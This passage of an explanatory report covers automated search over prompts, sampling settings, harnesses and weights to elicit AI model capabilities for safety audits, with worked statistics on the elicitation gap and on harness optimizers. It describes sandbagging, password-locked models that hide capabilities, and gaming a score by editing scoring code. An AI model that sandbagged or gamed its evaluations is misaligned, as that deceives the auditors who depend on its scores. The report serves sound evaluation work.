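# Automated search for capability-relevant configurations in fine-tuned and distilled AI models, and what it means for audits

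## What is a configuration, and why does it change what a model appears able to do?

Automated search for capability-relevant configurations uses software to try many ways of running or modifying an AI model and find those that give the highest scores on a test. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors test models partly to learn whether they could help someone do serious harm. Testing a model in a single setup can understate what it can do, and a search can show by how much. The problem is harder for a model made from another model, whether by further training, by copying its behaviour into a smaller model or by compressing it, because a setup that suits the original may not suit the new version.

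The setup can have a very large effect on a model's score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the open model Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 school mathematics problems several times and changed only the maximum length of the answer. The model got 0.08 percent right with a limit of eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18 percent right with a limit of 1,024. Eight tokens is clearly too few for a fair test, but 256 might seem a sensible default. At 256 the model got only 51.55 percent right, because the limit still cut 59 percent of its answers short.

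### Weights, prompts, sampling and harnesses

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are adjusted during training and determine the model's output for a given input. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights private and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

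The prompt is the model's input, and it can contain a question, instructions, documents or worked examples of the task. Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights.

A model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampling procedure then picks one. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature zero, also known as greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely one. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p.

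A harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and control loop. A model can only write text on its own, but a harness lets it run a program it has written, read the error message and try again.

### Ways of making one model from another

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model on its own customer letters. The fine-tuned model has the same structure as the original but different weights.

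LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B might be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the user can later remove BA to recover the original model.

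Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has its own weights and is usually smaller than the teacher.

Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, for instance four instead of sixteen, so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Verma points out that two four-bit copies of the same model can still differ in the quantization method, the data that guided the rounding, and the layers that the method skipped.

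Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it smaller or faster. How much ability the model loses depends on which weights are zeroed and how many.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model, such as knowledge about pathogens. Researchers dispute whether it removes them or only makes them harder to reach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, says that full removal would be ideal but that no technique has yet achieved it.

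A tuned version is a model made from another by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or pruning, and the untuned version is the model it was made from.

### Four kinds of configuration

A configuration is the set of all choices, besides the starting model, that affect the score. These choices apply to the input, the inference settings (inference means running a trained model), the harness and the weights.

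For record-keeping, the most important distinction is whether a configuration changes the model's weights. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of adapting a trained model, partly by what each one changes and how long the change lasts. A prompt has no effect on the model after the session ends, while fine-tuning produces a new version that somebody has to store, label and test. Everyday terms can obscure this difference. "Few-shot", for example, can mean either putting a handful of examples in the prompt or training on them, and Afdideh and colleagues note that only the training creates a new version of the model.

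Small changes to a model's input can greatly change its score. Verma put the same five worked examples before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and changed only the order of the examples. The score ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 percent. Verma tested one model and five of the 120 possible orders, so the result shows that order can matter but is weak evidence of how much it usually does. Fine-tuned models may be especially sensitive to such changes. *Augur* (2026) describes a tool that simulates reactions to product and policy changes, and compares three models under two prompts. The deployed model, which was tuned with LoRA, scored 0 percent with a generic prompt and 73 percent (eight of 11 cases) with the prompt used in its training, the largest difference among the three. Training had tied its output format to that prompt, and with the generic one it named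 actions that were not on the list of permitted answers. The test was small, but this mechanism is plausible and easy to check for.

**Inference settings** include the length limit, the temperature, the numerical precision of the computation and, in models that reason at length before answering, the budget for that reasoning. Quantization belongs with the weights, since it rewrites the stored numbers. Some inference settings hardly matter on some tests. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports results for four commercial models, each at five temperature and top-p settings, on one test of social bias and one of common sense. The scores moved by 0.3 to 1.6 points, no more than chance would explain. Both tests are multiple-choice, which leaves sampling little room to change the answer. The settings might well matter more on a long programming task.

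**Harness.** A harness includes the tools a model can use and the code that reads its answers. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. Verma saved one set of answers to the mathematics problems and scored it with three rules for finding the final number. The scores were 90.37, 87.87 and 54.59 percent; the lowest came from a rule that often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Much of the value of a good harness seems to come from simple details like this. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examines the harnesses from 72 runs in which one AI model built a harness for a weaker one. Nearly all of them had code that reliably extracted the chosen answer, and nearly all set the temperature to zero.

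**Changes to the weights.** Unlike the other kinds of change, these can give a model a new skill. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that revises both its harness and its weights, reports that on a task of writing fast code for graphics chips, training led the model to use design patterns it had never produced under any harness. If a score rises after training, the training may therefore have taught the model a skill or brought out one it already had. A rise after a change of temperature doesn't have this ambiguity.

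### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

If the score depends on so much besides the model, it is not obvious what it means for a model to "have" a capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives informal definitions. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability, leads the model to exhibit it. For translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but could not include a French-English dictionary. A capability is hidden from someone, such as an auditor, if the model possesses it but that person does not know which prompt brings it out.

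Whether a capability is hidden depends on who is testing the model, because the developer may know the right prompt when the auditor does not. To study this under controlled conditions, Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a specific string.

Their definition of possessing a capability covers what a person could exploit through an API, or what the model itself could use if its aims were bad. Prompts are the right thing to search over in those cases, and the definition deliberately excludes whatever only fine-tuning brings out. An auditor of an open-weight model needs a wider definition, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them. For that auditor, a model has a capability if it shows that capability in some permitted configuration of any of the four kinds, as long as the configuration does not itself supply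 the capability.

That last condition is harder to apply to training than to prompts. There is no sharp line between a few demonstrations that show a model what form of answer to give, which are like the request to act as a translator, and ten thousand that teach it French, which are like the dictionary. Shah and colleagues instead draw the line by effort. Elicitation means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of, and they define it by the amount of fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation that a motivated bad actor would plausibly put in. They also concede that some further improvement is always available, so nobody can say exactly when to stop.

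### The elicitation gap

Write S(m, c) for the score of model m in configuration c. Let c0 be the default configuration and C the set of configurations that the tester permits, with c0 among them. The elicitation gap is then

gap(m, C, c0) = max{ S(m, c) : c in C } − S(m, c0)

or in words, the best score in any permitted configuration minus the score in the default one.

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations, which varied the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and the method of scoring. All 26 configurations appear in published evaluations. In the default, the options were in their original order and labelled with letters, and the answer was read from the model's text. The table shows four of the models. The gap is each model's highest score minus its default score.

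| Model | Default | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 0.880 | 0.306 | 0.886 | 0.006 |
| qwen3-32b | 0.799 | 0.380 | 0.802 | 0.003 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 0.629 | 0.476 | 0.661 | 0.032 |
| llama3.2-3b | 0.547 | 0.395 | 0.608 | 0.061 |

The gap for gemma4-31b is tiny, even though its scores range over 58 points, because the default happened to be nearly the best of the 26 configurations. If the tester had used the worst configuration as the default, the gap would have been 58 points. Readers therefore can't interpret a gap unless the tester states the default.

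The gap also depends on C, the set of configurations considered, which varies with a person's access to the model. A customer who reaches a model through an API can vary the prompt, write a harness and adjust whichever sampling settings the company exposes. Somebody with the weights can do all of this and also retrain the model. The developer may also have a version from before any safety training. Adding configurations to C can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the gap for the person with the most access is at least as large as anyone else's. Parupudi's 26 configurations include no tools or fine-tuning, so the small gaps in the table don't show what effect those would have.

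Testers cannot try every configuration, so the best score they find is only a lower bound on the maximum over C. The search budget is the number of configurations they try, or the computing power they spend trying them. A high score can show that a model is able to do something, but a low score can only show that the configurations tried so far did not bring the ability out. This is why Greenblatt and colleagues call it difficult to show that a model does not possess a capability. A low score is stronger evidence that a capability is absent when the search was more thorough.

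The lower bound holds for a configuration's true score, but a test only estimates that score from a limited number of questions, and the top scorer among many configurations will usually have had some luck. The gap of 0.006 for gemma4-31b is about 22 questions out of 3,679, and choosing the best of 26 configurations on those same questions could account for part of it. To correct for this, the tester can score the chosen configuration again on a held-out set, which consists of test questions that the search did not use.

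A tester also has to use one configuration for the whole test. Parupudi reports that gemma4-31b got 98 percent of the questions right in at least one of the 26 configurations, but with four options per question and 26 attempts, guessing alone would produce a high score.

### Ability and willingness

A model can also score badly because it refuses to answer. Suppose a model refuses nine out of ten questions on a test of dangerous knowledge and answers 80 percent of the rest correctly. Its score is 8 percent. If it would do equally well on the questions it refused, it is capable of scoring 80 percent.

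In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) define capabilities as the tasks or functions a system can perform and how competently it can perform them. They define alignment as a propensity, a tendency to use those capabilities in line with human intentions. Training a model to refuse changes its propensity but may leave its capabilities unchanged. A model's score also understates its ability when it sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability on an evaluation. Sandbagging is harder to spot than a refusal because a wrong answer looks like an honest failure. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), models that experimenters had told to underperform regained accuracy under elicitation, as did models trained to underperform. The trained models are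 examples of model organisms, which researchers deliberately give a known property so that they can test detection methods on them.

An auditor who wants to know the worst that a model could do in the wrong hands should follow Shah and colleagues and test a version whose capabilities the safeguards do not suppress, since fine-tuning can easily strip the safeguards from a stolen or published model. Testing the version with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user will get.

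The elicitation gap measures ability and does not apply neatly to tests of tendency. *SafetyRepro* (2026) covers five such benchmarks, for truthfulness, bias, toxicity and needless refusal among other things, and finds that their scores also change with the prompt template, the sampling and the scoring method, even when the model stays the same. But a model's least biased behaviour in any configuration is not much use to an auditor, who would rather know how it behaves in the configuration people will use, and how badly it behaves in the worst one they are likely to meet.

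## How does an automated search over configurations work?

In an automated search, a program chooses a configuration, runs the test, records the score and chooses again. Trying configurations by hand is slow, and testers tend to end up with variations on whatever they thought of first. Most of the automated methods come from hyperparameter optimization, which tunes the settings that a developer fixes before training starts. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The same methods apply to a temperature, a prompt template or anything else that a program can change and then score.

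### The loop

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, ran searches that illustrate most of the steps. They wanted to know whether the effects of MUDMAN, an unlearning method, survive further training better than those of other methods. For each trial, an open-source search tool called Optuna picked a combination of settings. They applied a method with those settings, trained the model again on the subject it was supposed to have forgotten, and measured how much of that knowledge came back.

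The tester first defines the search space, which lists the settings that can vary and the values each can take. Sondej and colleagues varied six settings in most of their searches on MUDMAN. Search tools generally accept a few simple types of setting. LLMTuna, a tool released with *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), accepts decimal numbers, whole numbers and choices from a list. Numeric settings usually need upper and lower bounds, and a search can't find good values outside them. Sondej and colleagues therefore checked that their ranges were wide enough to include the best values.

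Next, the tester sets an objective, which is the number to maximize or minimize, and often a constraint. Sondej and colleagues maximized the model's prediction error on the "forgotten" text after retraining. They rejected any trial in which the error on other text rose by more than 0.05, because otherwise the search could have raised the first error by damaging the model in general. For an auditor, the objective would usually be the score on a capability test. The constraint might cap the cost per question or rule out prompts that contain the answers.

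Everything outside the search space has to stay fixed. A program that could edit the scoring code, for example, might raise the score without improving anything. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which compared search methods on 30 machine-learning tasks, allowed changes only to listed settings and locked the data, the metric and the scoring code.

The program then proposes a configuration, scores it and adds the result to its history. Before trial t, the history is

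H(t) = {(c1, y1), (c2, y2), ..., (c(t−1), y(t−1))}

where each c is a configuration and each y is its score. A proposer is a rule that turns this history into the next configuration. Crashed trials need a score too, or the proposer has no reason to avoid more of them. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, used a measure on which lower is better and normal results were close to 1. They gave a score of 100 to any run that exhausted the computer's memory.

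The loop repeats until the search budget runs out. The tester then takes the best configuration and scores it again on a held-out set.

### Grid search, random search and coverage

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting. It works for two or three settings but quickly becomes impractical as more are added. Ferreira and colleagues tuned 14 settings, and a grid with five values for each would have about 6.1 billion combinations.

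Random search draws a value for every setting independently in each trial. It works with any number of trials, and it is often more efficient than a grid because usually only some of the settings matter. With two settings and nine trials, a three-by-three grid tests only three values of each setting, while random search tests nine. If one setting has no effect, two thirds of the grid's trials are wasted because they repeat values of the other setting.

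Random search also has the advantage that a tester can calculate its chance of success. Suppose that a fraction p of the space brings out some capability. The chance that at least one of n random draws lands in that part of the space is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Forty draws is a realistic budget because TamperBench, a benchmark for the safeguards of open-weight models, uses 40 trials per search. The table shows what 40 draws achieve and how many are needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one hit.

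| Share of the space that works | Chance of a hit in 40 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 59 |
| 1% | 33% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 2,995 |

An auditor doesn't know p, but can use the formula in reverse to set an upper limit on it. If 40 random draws all fail, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at most about 7.2 percent of the space works. This limit is fairly weak, and it applies only to the space that the tester defined. If the tester left out the kind of configuration that works, p is zero and no number of draws will find one.

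The fraction p also depends on how the program draws values. Learning rates, for example, usually need a logarithmic scale, which makes a value between 0.001 and 0.01 as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1. On a linear scale, about nine in ten draws between 0.001 and 0.1 would be above 0.01, and a capability that needed a low learning rate would be much harder to find.

Random search is impractical when only a tiny fraction of configurations reveal the capability. For example, if a password-locked model's password is eight lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities.

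### Proposers that learn from earlier trials

Unlike random search, which ignores the results of earlier trials, Bayesian optimization uses them to build a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the predicted score and its uncertainty into a single number for each candidate. As Yu, Song and colleagues explain in *Large Discovery Models* (2026), this function balances exploitation (trying configurations with high predicted scores) against exploration (trying those whose scores are uncertain).

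The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which Optuna offers, divides past trials into a good group and the rest instead of predicting a score for each configuration. It estimates how common each configuration x is in each group, as a density l(x) among the good trials and g(x) among the rest. The program then draws some candidates from l and runs the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x).

Suppose a search has finished 40 trials and counts the best ten as good. Six of those ten used a low temperature, compared with three of the other 30, so the ratio of the two shares is 0.6/0.1, or 6. One of the good trials and 12 of the others used a high temperature, which gives a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The next trial will therefore probably use a low temperature. The real method uses smooth curves instead of these counts. "Tree-structured" means that some settings exist only when another setting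 has a certain value. For instance, the size of the LoRA matrices matters only in trials that use LoRA.

The ratio has a mathematical justification. If γ is the fraction of trials that count as good, the expected improvement from trying x is proportional to

1 / (γ + (1 − γ) · g(x)/l(x))

which is largest when l(x)/g(x) is largest.

TPE needs results from earlier trials before it can do this. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, note that Optuna's version runs ten random trials by default before it starts to use the ratio. With that default, a ten-trial TPE search is therefore a random search.

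With larger budgets, TPE's advantage over random search depends on the problem. Ferreira and colleagues tuned the training of a small language model and measured how many bits it needed to encode each byte of unseen text (fewer is better). The starting configuration needed about 0.991. Random search reduced this to 0.987 on average, and TPE reduced it to 0.977. Rodrigues and colleagues tuned classifiers for eight ordinary data tables. After 40 trials, random search had reached 90.0 percent accuracy and TPE 90.1 percent.

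Much of the difference probably comes from crashes. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, 56 percent of random trials ran out of memory, compared with 11 percent for TPE, which had learned where the crashes were. When a capability appears only in one small region of the space and every other configuration scores about the same, TPE has no such pattern to learn from. It may even concentrate on the wrong region because a few scores there were high by chance. An auditor looking for a hidden capability should therefore probably keep some trials random.

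**Evolutionary search** keeps the best configurations and alters or combines them to make new ones. CMA-ES, a common version for numerical settings, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around a central configuration. It scores them, moves the center toward the better ones, and adjusts the width and direction of the spread. Its results can depend heavily on luck early in the search. In three runs by Ferreira and colleagues, the best scores from CMA-ES ranged from 0.974, which was better than TPE's average, to 0.983.

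**Early stopping** saves money by ending weak trials before they finish, and it can be combined with any of these proposers. In successive halving, a tester might score 64 configurations on 25 questions each, keep the best 32 and score them on 50 questions, then keep halving the group and doubling the questions until four configurations remain for a 400-question test. This takes 8,000 answers, compared with 25,600 for running the full test on all 64. But a score from 25 questions is very noisy, so the first round can easily eliminate a good configuration.

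Rodrigues and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. Successive halving used the equivalent of about six full trials, compared with 40 for the other statistical methods. On one dataset, where the choice of settings mattered a lot, it scored 79.3 percent on held-out data, close to the full searches' 79.8 to 82.4 percent. On another, it scored only 89.4 percent, while the full searches all scored at least 93.6 percent.

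A search can also stop training candidates early. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning*, trained each candidate image-segmentation model for one pass through the data, then trained the best one for the full 30 passes. This assumes that configurations that do well early also do well later. An auditor searching over fine-tuning settings should check that assumption on a few full runs, because the search would otherwise miss a skill that appears late in training.

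### Language models as proposers

A language model can also read the results of past trials and propose the next one. LLMTuna gives the model the past configurations and scores, descriptions of the settings, and any useful context, such as the training code. The model returns its proposal in a fixed format, and the program runs the trial and records the score.

A language model is useful in the search because it starts with some information about the settings. In one trial by Ferreira and colleagues, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, which are powers of two and suit the hardware better. A purely statistical method would have to discover this through trial and error.

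It is less clear that this knowledge improves searches. Ferreira and colleagues tested nine methods for 24 hours each on one graphics processor (GPU), with three runs per method. Some language models could only choose values for the 14 settings, while others could rewrite the training code. A hybrid method, Centaur, ran CMA-ES but let a language model revise the proposal in 30 percent of trials. The table shows average scores, where lower is better.

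| Proposer | Best score found | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

The language model that could only choose settings did worse than random search. It hardly ever crashed, but it made tiny changes to a configuration it had already settled on. Rewriting code worked much better, and with Opus 4.6 it about matched TPE. The hybrid with Opus 4.6 did best, but giving the language model more control made results worse. When Qwen3.5-27B handled 80 percent of the trials, the hybrid's score worsened from 0.9763 to 0.9902. These results come from a single task and only three runs per method, so small differences in the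 table mean little. The time limit also excluded the time the language models spent writing proposals.

The starting configuration can also make a language-model search look better than it is. In Rodrigues and colleagues' experiments, such a search reached 88.7 percent accuracy on its first trial, well ahead of the statistical methods, but that trial used a default configuration that the experimenters had written into the program, before the language model had proposed anything. When random search also started from the default, the language model led by 0.20 points after two trials, had lost its lead by the fifth and was 0.37 points behind after 12. On the dataset where settings mattered most, the language model stayed near the default and scored 73.3 percent on held-out data, while random search found a configuration that scored 82.4 percent.

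Huai and colleagues got a result more favorable to language models, with only five trials per task. They scored each method from −1 to 1, where 0 means no improvement on the starting configuration and 1 means matching the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, while random search scored −0.034 and TPE −0.113. But they scored the last trial of each search rather than the best one. This puts random search at a large disadvantage, because its fifth draw is no better on average than its first. Five trials are also too few for TPE to learn much. An auditor would keep the best of the five, so the language models' real advantage is probably smaller than these scores suggest.

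Still, language models are most promising when each trial takes so much compute that only a few are possible. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the results of experiments that took little compute, then had it choose settings for more demanding ones, with budgets of one to five trials. Training reduced average regret from 0.247 to 0.035, where regret is the distance between the best configuration found and the best one known, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trials were lookups in a large table of finished experiments, which made the study feasible but limited it to configurations that somebody had already run.

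A language model can also suggest candidates for a statistical method to choose among. Yu and colleagues tried this on the same kind of training task as Ferreira and colleagues, and report an improvement 2.4 times as large as a language model achieved alone. Hu and colleagues instead used evolutionary and random search to produce the candidates and a language model to pick one. On one image-classification benchmark, this reached 46.5 percent accuracy, compared with 42.5 percent when the language model had to write out configurations itself. Plain random search reached 46.0 percent, so most of that gain only made up for the poor results of having the language model write configurations.

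For an audit with a few dozen trials and mostly numerical settings, TPE or random search is a sensible choice, as long as the default configuration is among the trials. Language models are much more useful for searching over prompts and harness code, because there is no obvious way to sample a paragraph of instructions from a normal distribution. Harness optimizers (programs that revise a harness to raise its score) use language models to write the changes.

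### Why the winning score is too high

Luck can add a lot to the winning score. Suppose that 40 configurations all have a true score of 50 percent, and that the tester tries each on 100 questions. The standard error of each measured score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five percentage points. The highest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.16 standard errors above the mean. The best configuration will therefore appear to score about 61 percent, even though it is no better than the others. If the default configuration scored 50 percent, the tester would report an elicitation gap of 11 points when the true gap is zero.

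Larger searches make this worse. With 299 equally good configurations, matching the number of draws in the coverage example, the best would appear to score about 64 percent. Using more questions helps. With 1,000 questions and 40 configurations, the winner would appear to score about 53 percent. The false gain is also smaller when all configurations answer the same questions, as they normally do, because they tend to get the same ones right and wrong. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the false gain from 40 trials on 100 questions falls from about 11 points to about eight.

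A held-out set removes the bias because the winner was lucky only on the questions used in the search. On 100 new questions, the winner in the example would score 50 percent on average. Any one measurement could still be off by about ten points, so the held-out set should be as large as is practical. The tester should also run the default configuration on the same new questions and report the difference.

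The held-out set gives an unbiased score only if the tester doesn't use it to choose the configuration. If the tester scores the five best configurations on it and reports the highest result, some of the bias returns. With 100 questions and five equally good configurations, this would inflate the score by almost six points. Bias also returns if the tester dislikes the held-out result, searches further and reuses the same questions.

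In experiments by Rodrigues and colleagues, the language model's proposals raised accuracy by 0.40 points on the data used for the search, and according to the statistical test, this gain was unlikely to be due to chance. The gain did not carry over to held-out data, where accuracy changed by −0.01 points.

Retesting the winner on a held-out set corrects its score, but the search may still have picked the wrong configuration. Suppose that one of 40 configurations truly scores 60 percent and the other 39 score 50. With 100 questions, the best configuration gets the highest score only about 45 percent of the time, because one of the others often scores higher by chance. With 400 questions, it gets the highest score about 95 percent of the time. A tester who uses too much of the budget on trying more configurations, and too little on questions, can therefore test the best configuration and fail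 to select it.

Sondej and colleagues dealt with luck differently. They reported the average of the last 30 valid trials in most of their searches, and of the last 60 in those that used the most compute. This works well for comparing methods, since one lucky trial hardly affects the average. An auditor who wants to know the most a model can do needs the best configuration instead, scored on held-out data.

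### What a search costs

Sondej and colleagues report how long their searches took on one Nvidia L40, a data-center GPU. The searches in the first three rows of the table used prediction error as the objective. In the last row, the objective was accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serves as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge of biology. The time per trial is the total time divided by the number of trials.

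| Search | Trials | Total time | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million weights | 800 | 4 hours | 18 seconds |
| SmolLM, 135 million weights | 500 | 9 hours | 65 seconds |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 500 | 7 hours | 50 seconds |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, WMDP-Bio | 300 | 20 hours | 4 minutes |

The larger Llama model took less time than SmolLM because each of its trials had fewer than half as many training steps. Each comparison of methods required five searches, so the total time ranged from about 20 to 100 hours.

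At four minutes per trial, the 299 random draws in the coverage example would take only about 20 hours on one GPU. But these models are tiny by current standards. If computing time per trial grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same search on a model with 70 billion weights would take about 1,400 GPU-hours. The true figure could differ a lot depending on the length of training, the test and the hardware.

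When each trial takes a lot of compute, a search can tune fewer settings. For the WMDP-Bio searches, Sondej and colleagues tuned only the two most important settings and used their earlier searches, which took less compute, to choose values for the rest. This let 300 trials cover the two settings much more thoroughly, but it assumed that the values from the earlier searches would still work well in the new experiment.

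## How much do searches over prompts and harnesses raise measured capability?

A search over prompts and harnesses leaves the model's weights alone, so anyone with API access can run one. People were improving finished models by hand before programs could do it for them, and Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much those improvements were worth. They reviewed techniques such as giving the model worked examples, letting it browse the web, and generating many answers and choosing the best. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

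CEG = C′ / C

A technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that scores as well without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools had a CEG of more than 20 on those tests.

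Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Some, including Toolformer's tools, needed fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Others changed only the prompt or the harness. Asking a model to reason step by step had a CEG of more than 9 on many tests. LATS is an early harness for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, usually with tools. It had a CEG of more than 10 on a programming test, but made the model about 80 times as expensive to run.

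These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their estimates are only lower bounds. A CEG of 5 on one test also overstates the model's overall improvement, since a tool like a calculator helps with arithmetic, while five times the training compute makes a model better at most things. The review covers techniques that researchers chose to publish, presumably because they worked. Developers have since trained many models to reason step by step without being prompted, so part of the gain from 2023 is now in the default configuration.

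Since then, researchers have begun to automate harness design, and they usually report the gain in percentage points. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent rewrites the whole harness, using detailed records of how earlier versions performed. One harness it found raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level math problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that were not used in the search.

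### How AutoSaddler revises a harness

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness optimizer that can change the prompt, the tools and the "middleware", the code that runs the agent's loop and can insert reminders before the agent uses a tool. The experimenters first divide the tasks into training, development and test sets. In each round, the program runs the current harness on a small batch of training tasks and records every step. A language model then reads the harness code and the records of the failed tasks, looks for the cause of the failures and writes a patch. The model has no access to the scoring code or the benchmark data.

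The program runs the patched harness on the same batch. If the score rises, it also runs the development tasks, to check that the patch helps with more than the tasks that led to it. The language model compares the results before and after the patch and sorts the tasks into those that the patch fixed, those that it broke, and those that still fail or still pass. It writes down the lessons, and the program stores them with the patch and its scores.

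The language model reads this whole history to build the next harness and can combine patches from several earlier versions. When the search budget runs out, the program picks the version with the highest development score, and the experimenters run it on the test set.

The search favors code patches, such as a new tool or a bug fix, in early rounds and changes to the wording of instructions in later rounds. Without this schedule and a fixed list of patch types, 91.5 percent of patches changed only wording. This was a poor use of the search budget, because wording changes broke 17 percent of previously passing tasks, compared with 8 percent for code changes.

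Park and colleagues tested the method with Claude Opus 4.6 on GAIA2 (an assistant in a simulated smartphone), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work). They compared it with Meta-Harness and with GEPA, which revises only the prompt. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Original harness | GEPA | Meta-Harness | AutoSaddler |
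|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | 300 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 62.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 237 | 37.3 | 42.5 | 35.3 | 46.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 50.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain on SWE-Bench Pro as 9.6 points, and the 8.4 in its results section is almost certainly an error. The two scores in the table differ by 9.6, and averaging the results for the three software projects, weighted by number of tasks, gives the same two scores. The gain was 17.4 points on one project but only 5.5 and 2.4 on the other two.

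On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain of 10 points amounts to four tasks. Park and colleagues report test results for two harnesses from this search, and the other gained only 5 points. In their tests, Terminus KIRA, a harness experts had tuned by hand, scored 47.5 percent. An auditor who already had that harness would have gained only one more task from the search.

On GAIA2, the only benchmark these figures cover, AutoSaddler used about 1,000 task runs, compared with about 2,800 each for GEPA and Meta-Harness. It saved runs mainly by testing each patch on the development tasks only if it had already helped on the training batch. Writing and checking each patch cost $14.56 on top of the task runs, so 50 rounds would add about $730.

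A second search on GAIA2 found a harness that scored 58.6 percent on one part of the test set, compared with 60.7 percent for the harness from the first search and 51.5 percent for the original. The gains of 7.1 and 9.2 points are larger than the 2.1-point difference between the two searches, though two searches are a small sample.

### A tree search with 15 attempts

*HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every working version of the harness in a tree and picks the next one to revise by a weighted random choice among the five best so far. Scores determine 65 percent of the probability, and the other 35 percent favors versions that have had few revisions. Bayesian optimization also has to balance exploitation and exploration in this way.

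With GPT-5.4-mini, searching over 15 candidates per benchmark raised the average test score on six benchmarks from 58.6 to 69.5 percent. The gains ranged from 4.2 points on a programming benchmark to 21.7 on a simulated shopping site. Hong and colleagues ran each candidate five times on about 100 tasks, so a full search took around 7,500 task runs, compared with AutoSaddler's 1,000. The last 12 candidates raised the average best score on the validation tasks only from 71.5 to 74.2 percent.

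Meta-Harness gained an average of 6.9 points in these experiments, but in those by Park and colleagues it gained only 0.2 points on GAIA2 and lost 2 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Both teams had to adapt or rerun a competing method on their own benchmarks, so a ranking of optimizers is less reliable than the finding that a search can beat its starting harness.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

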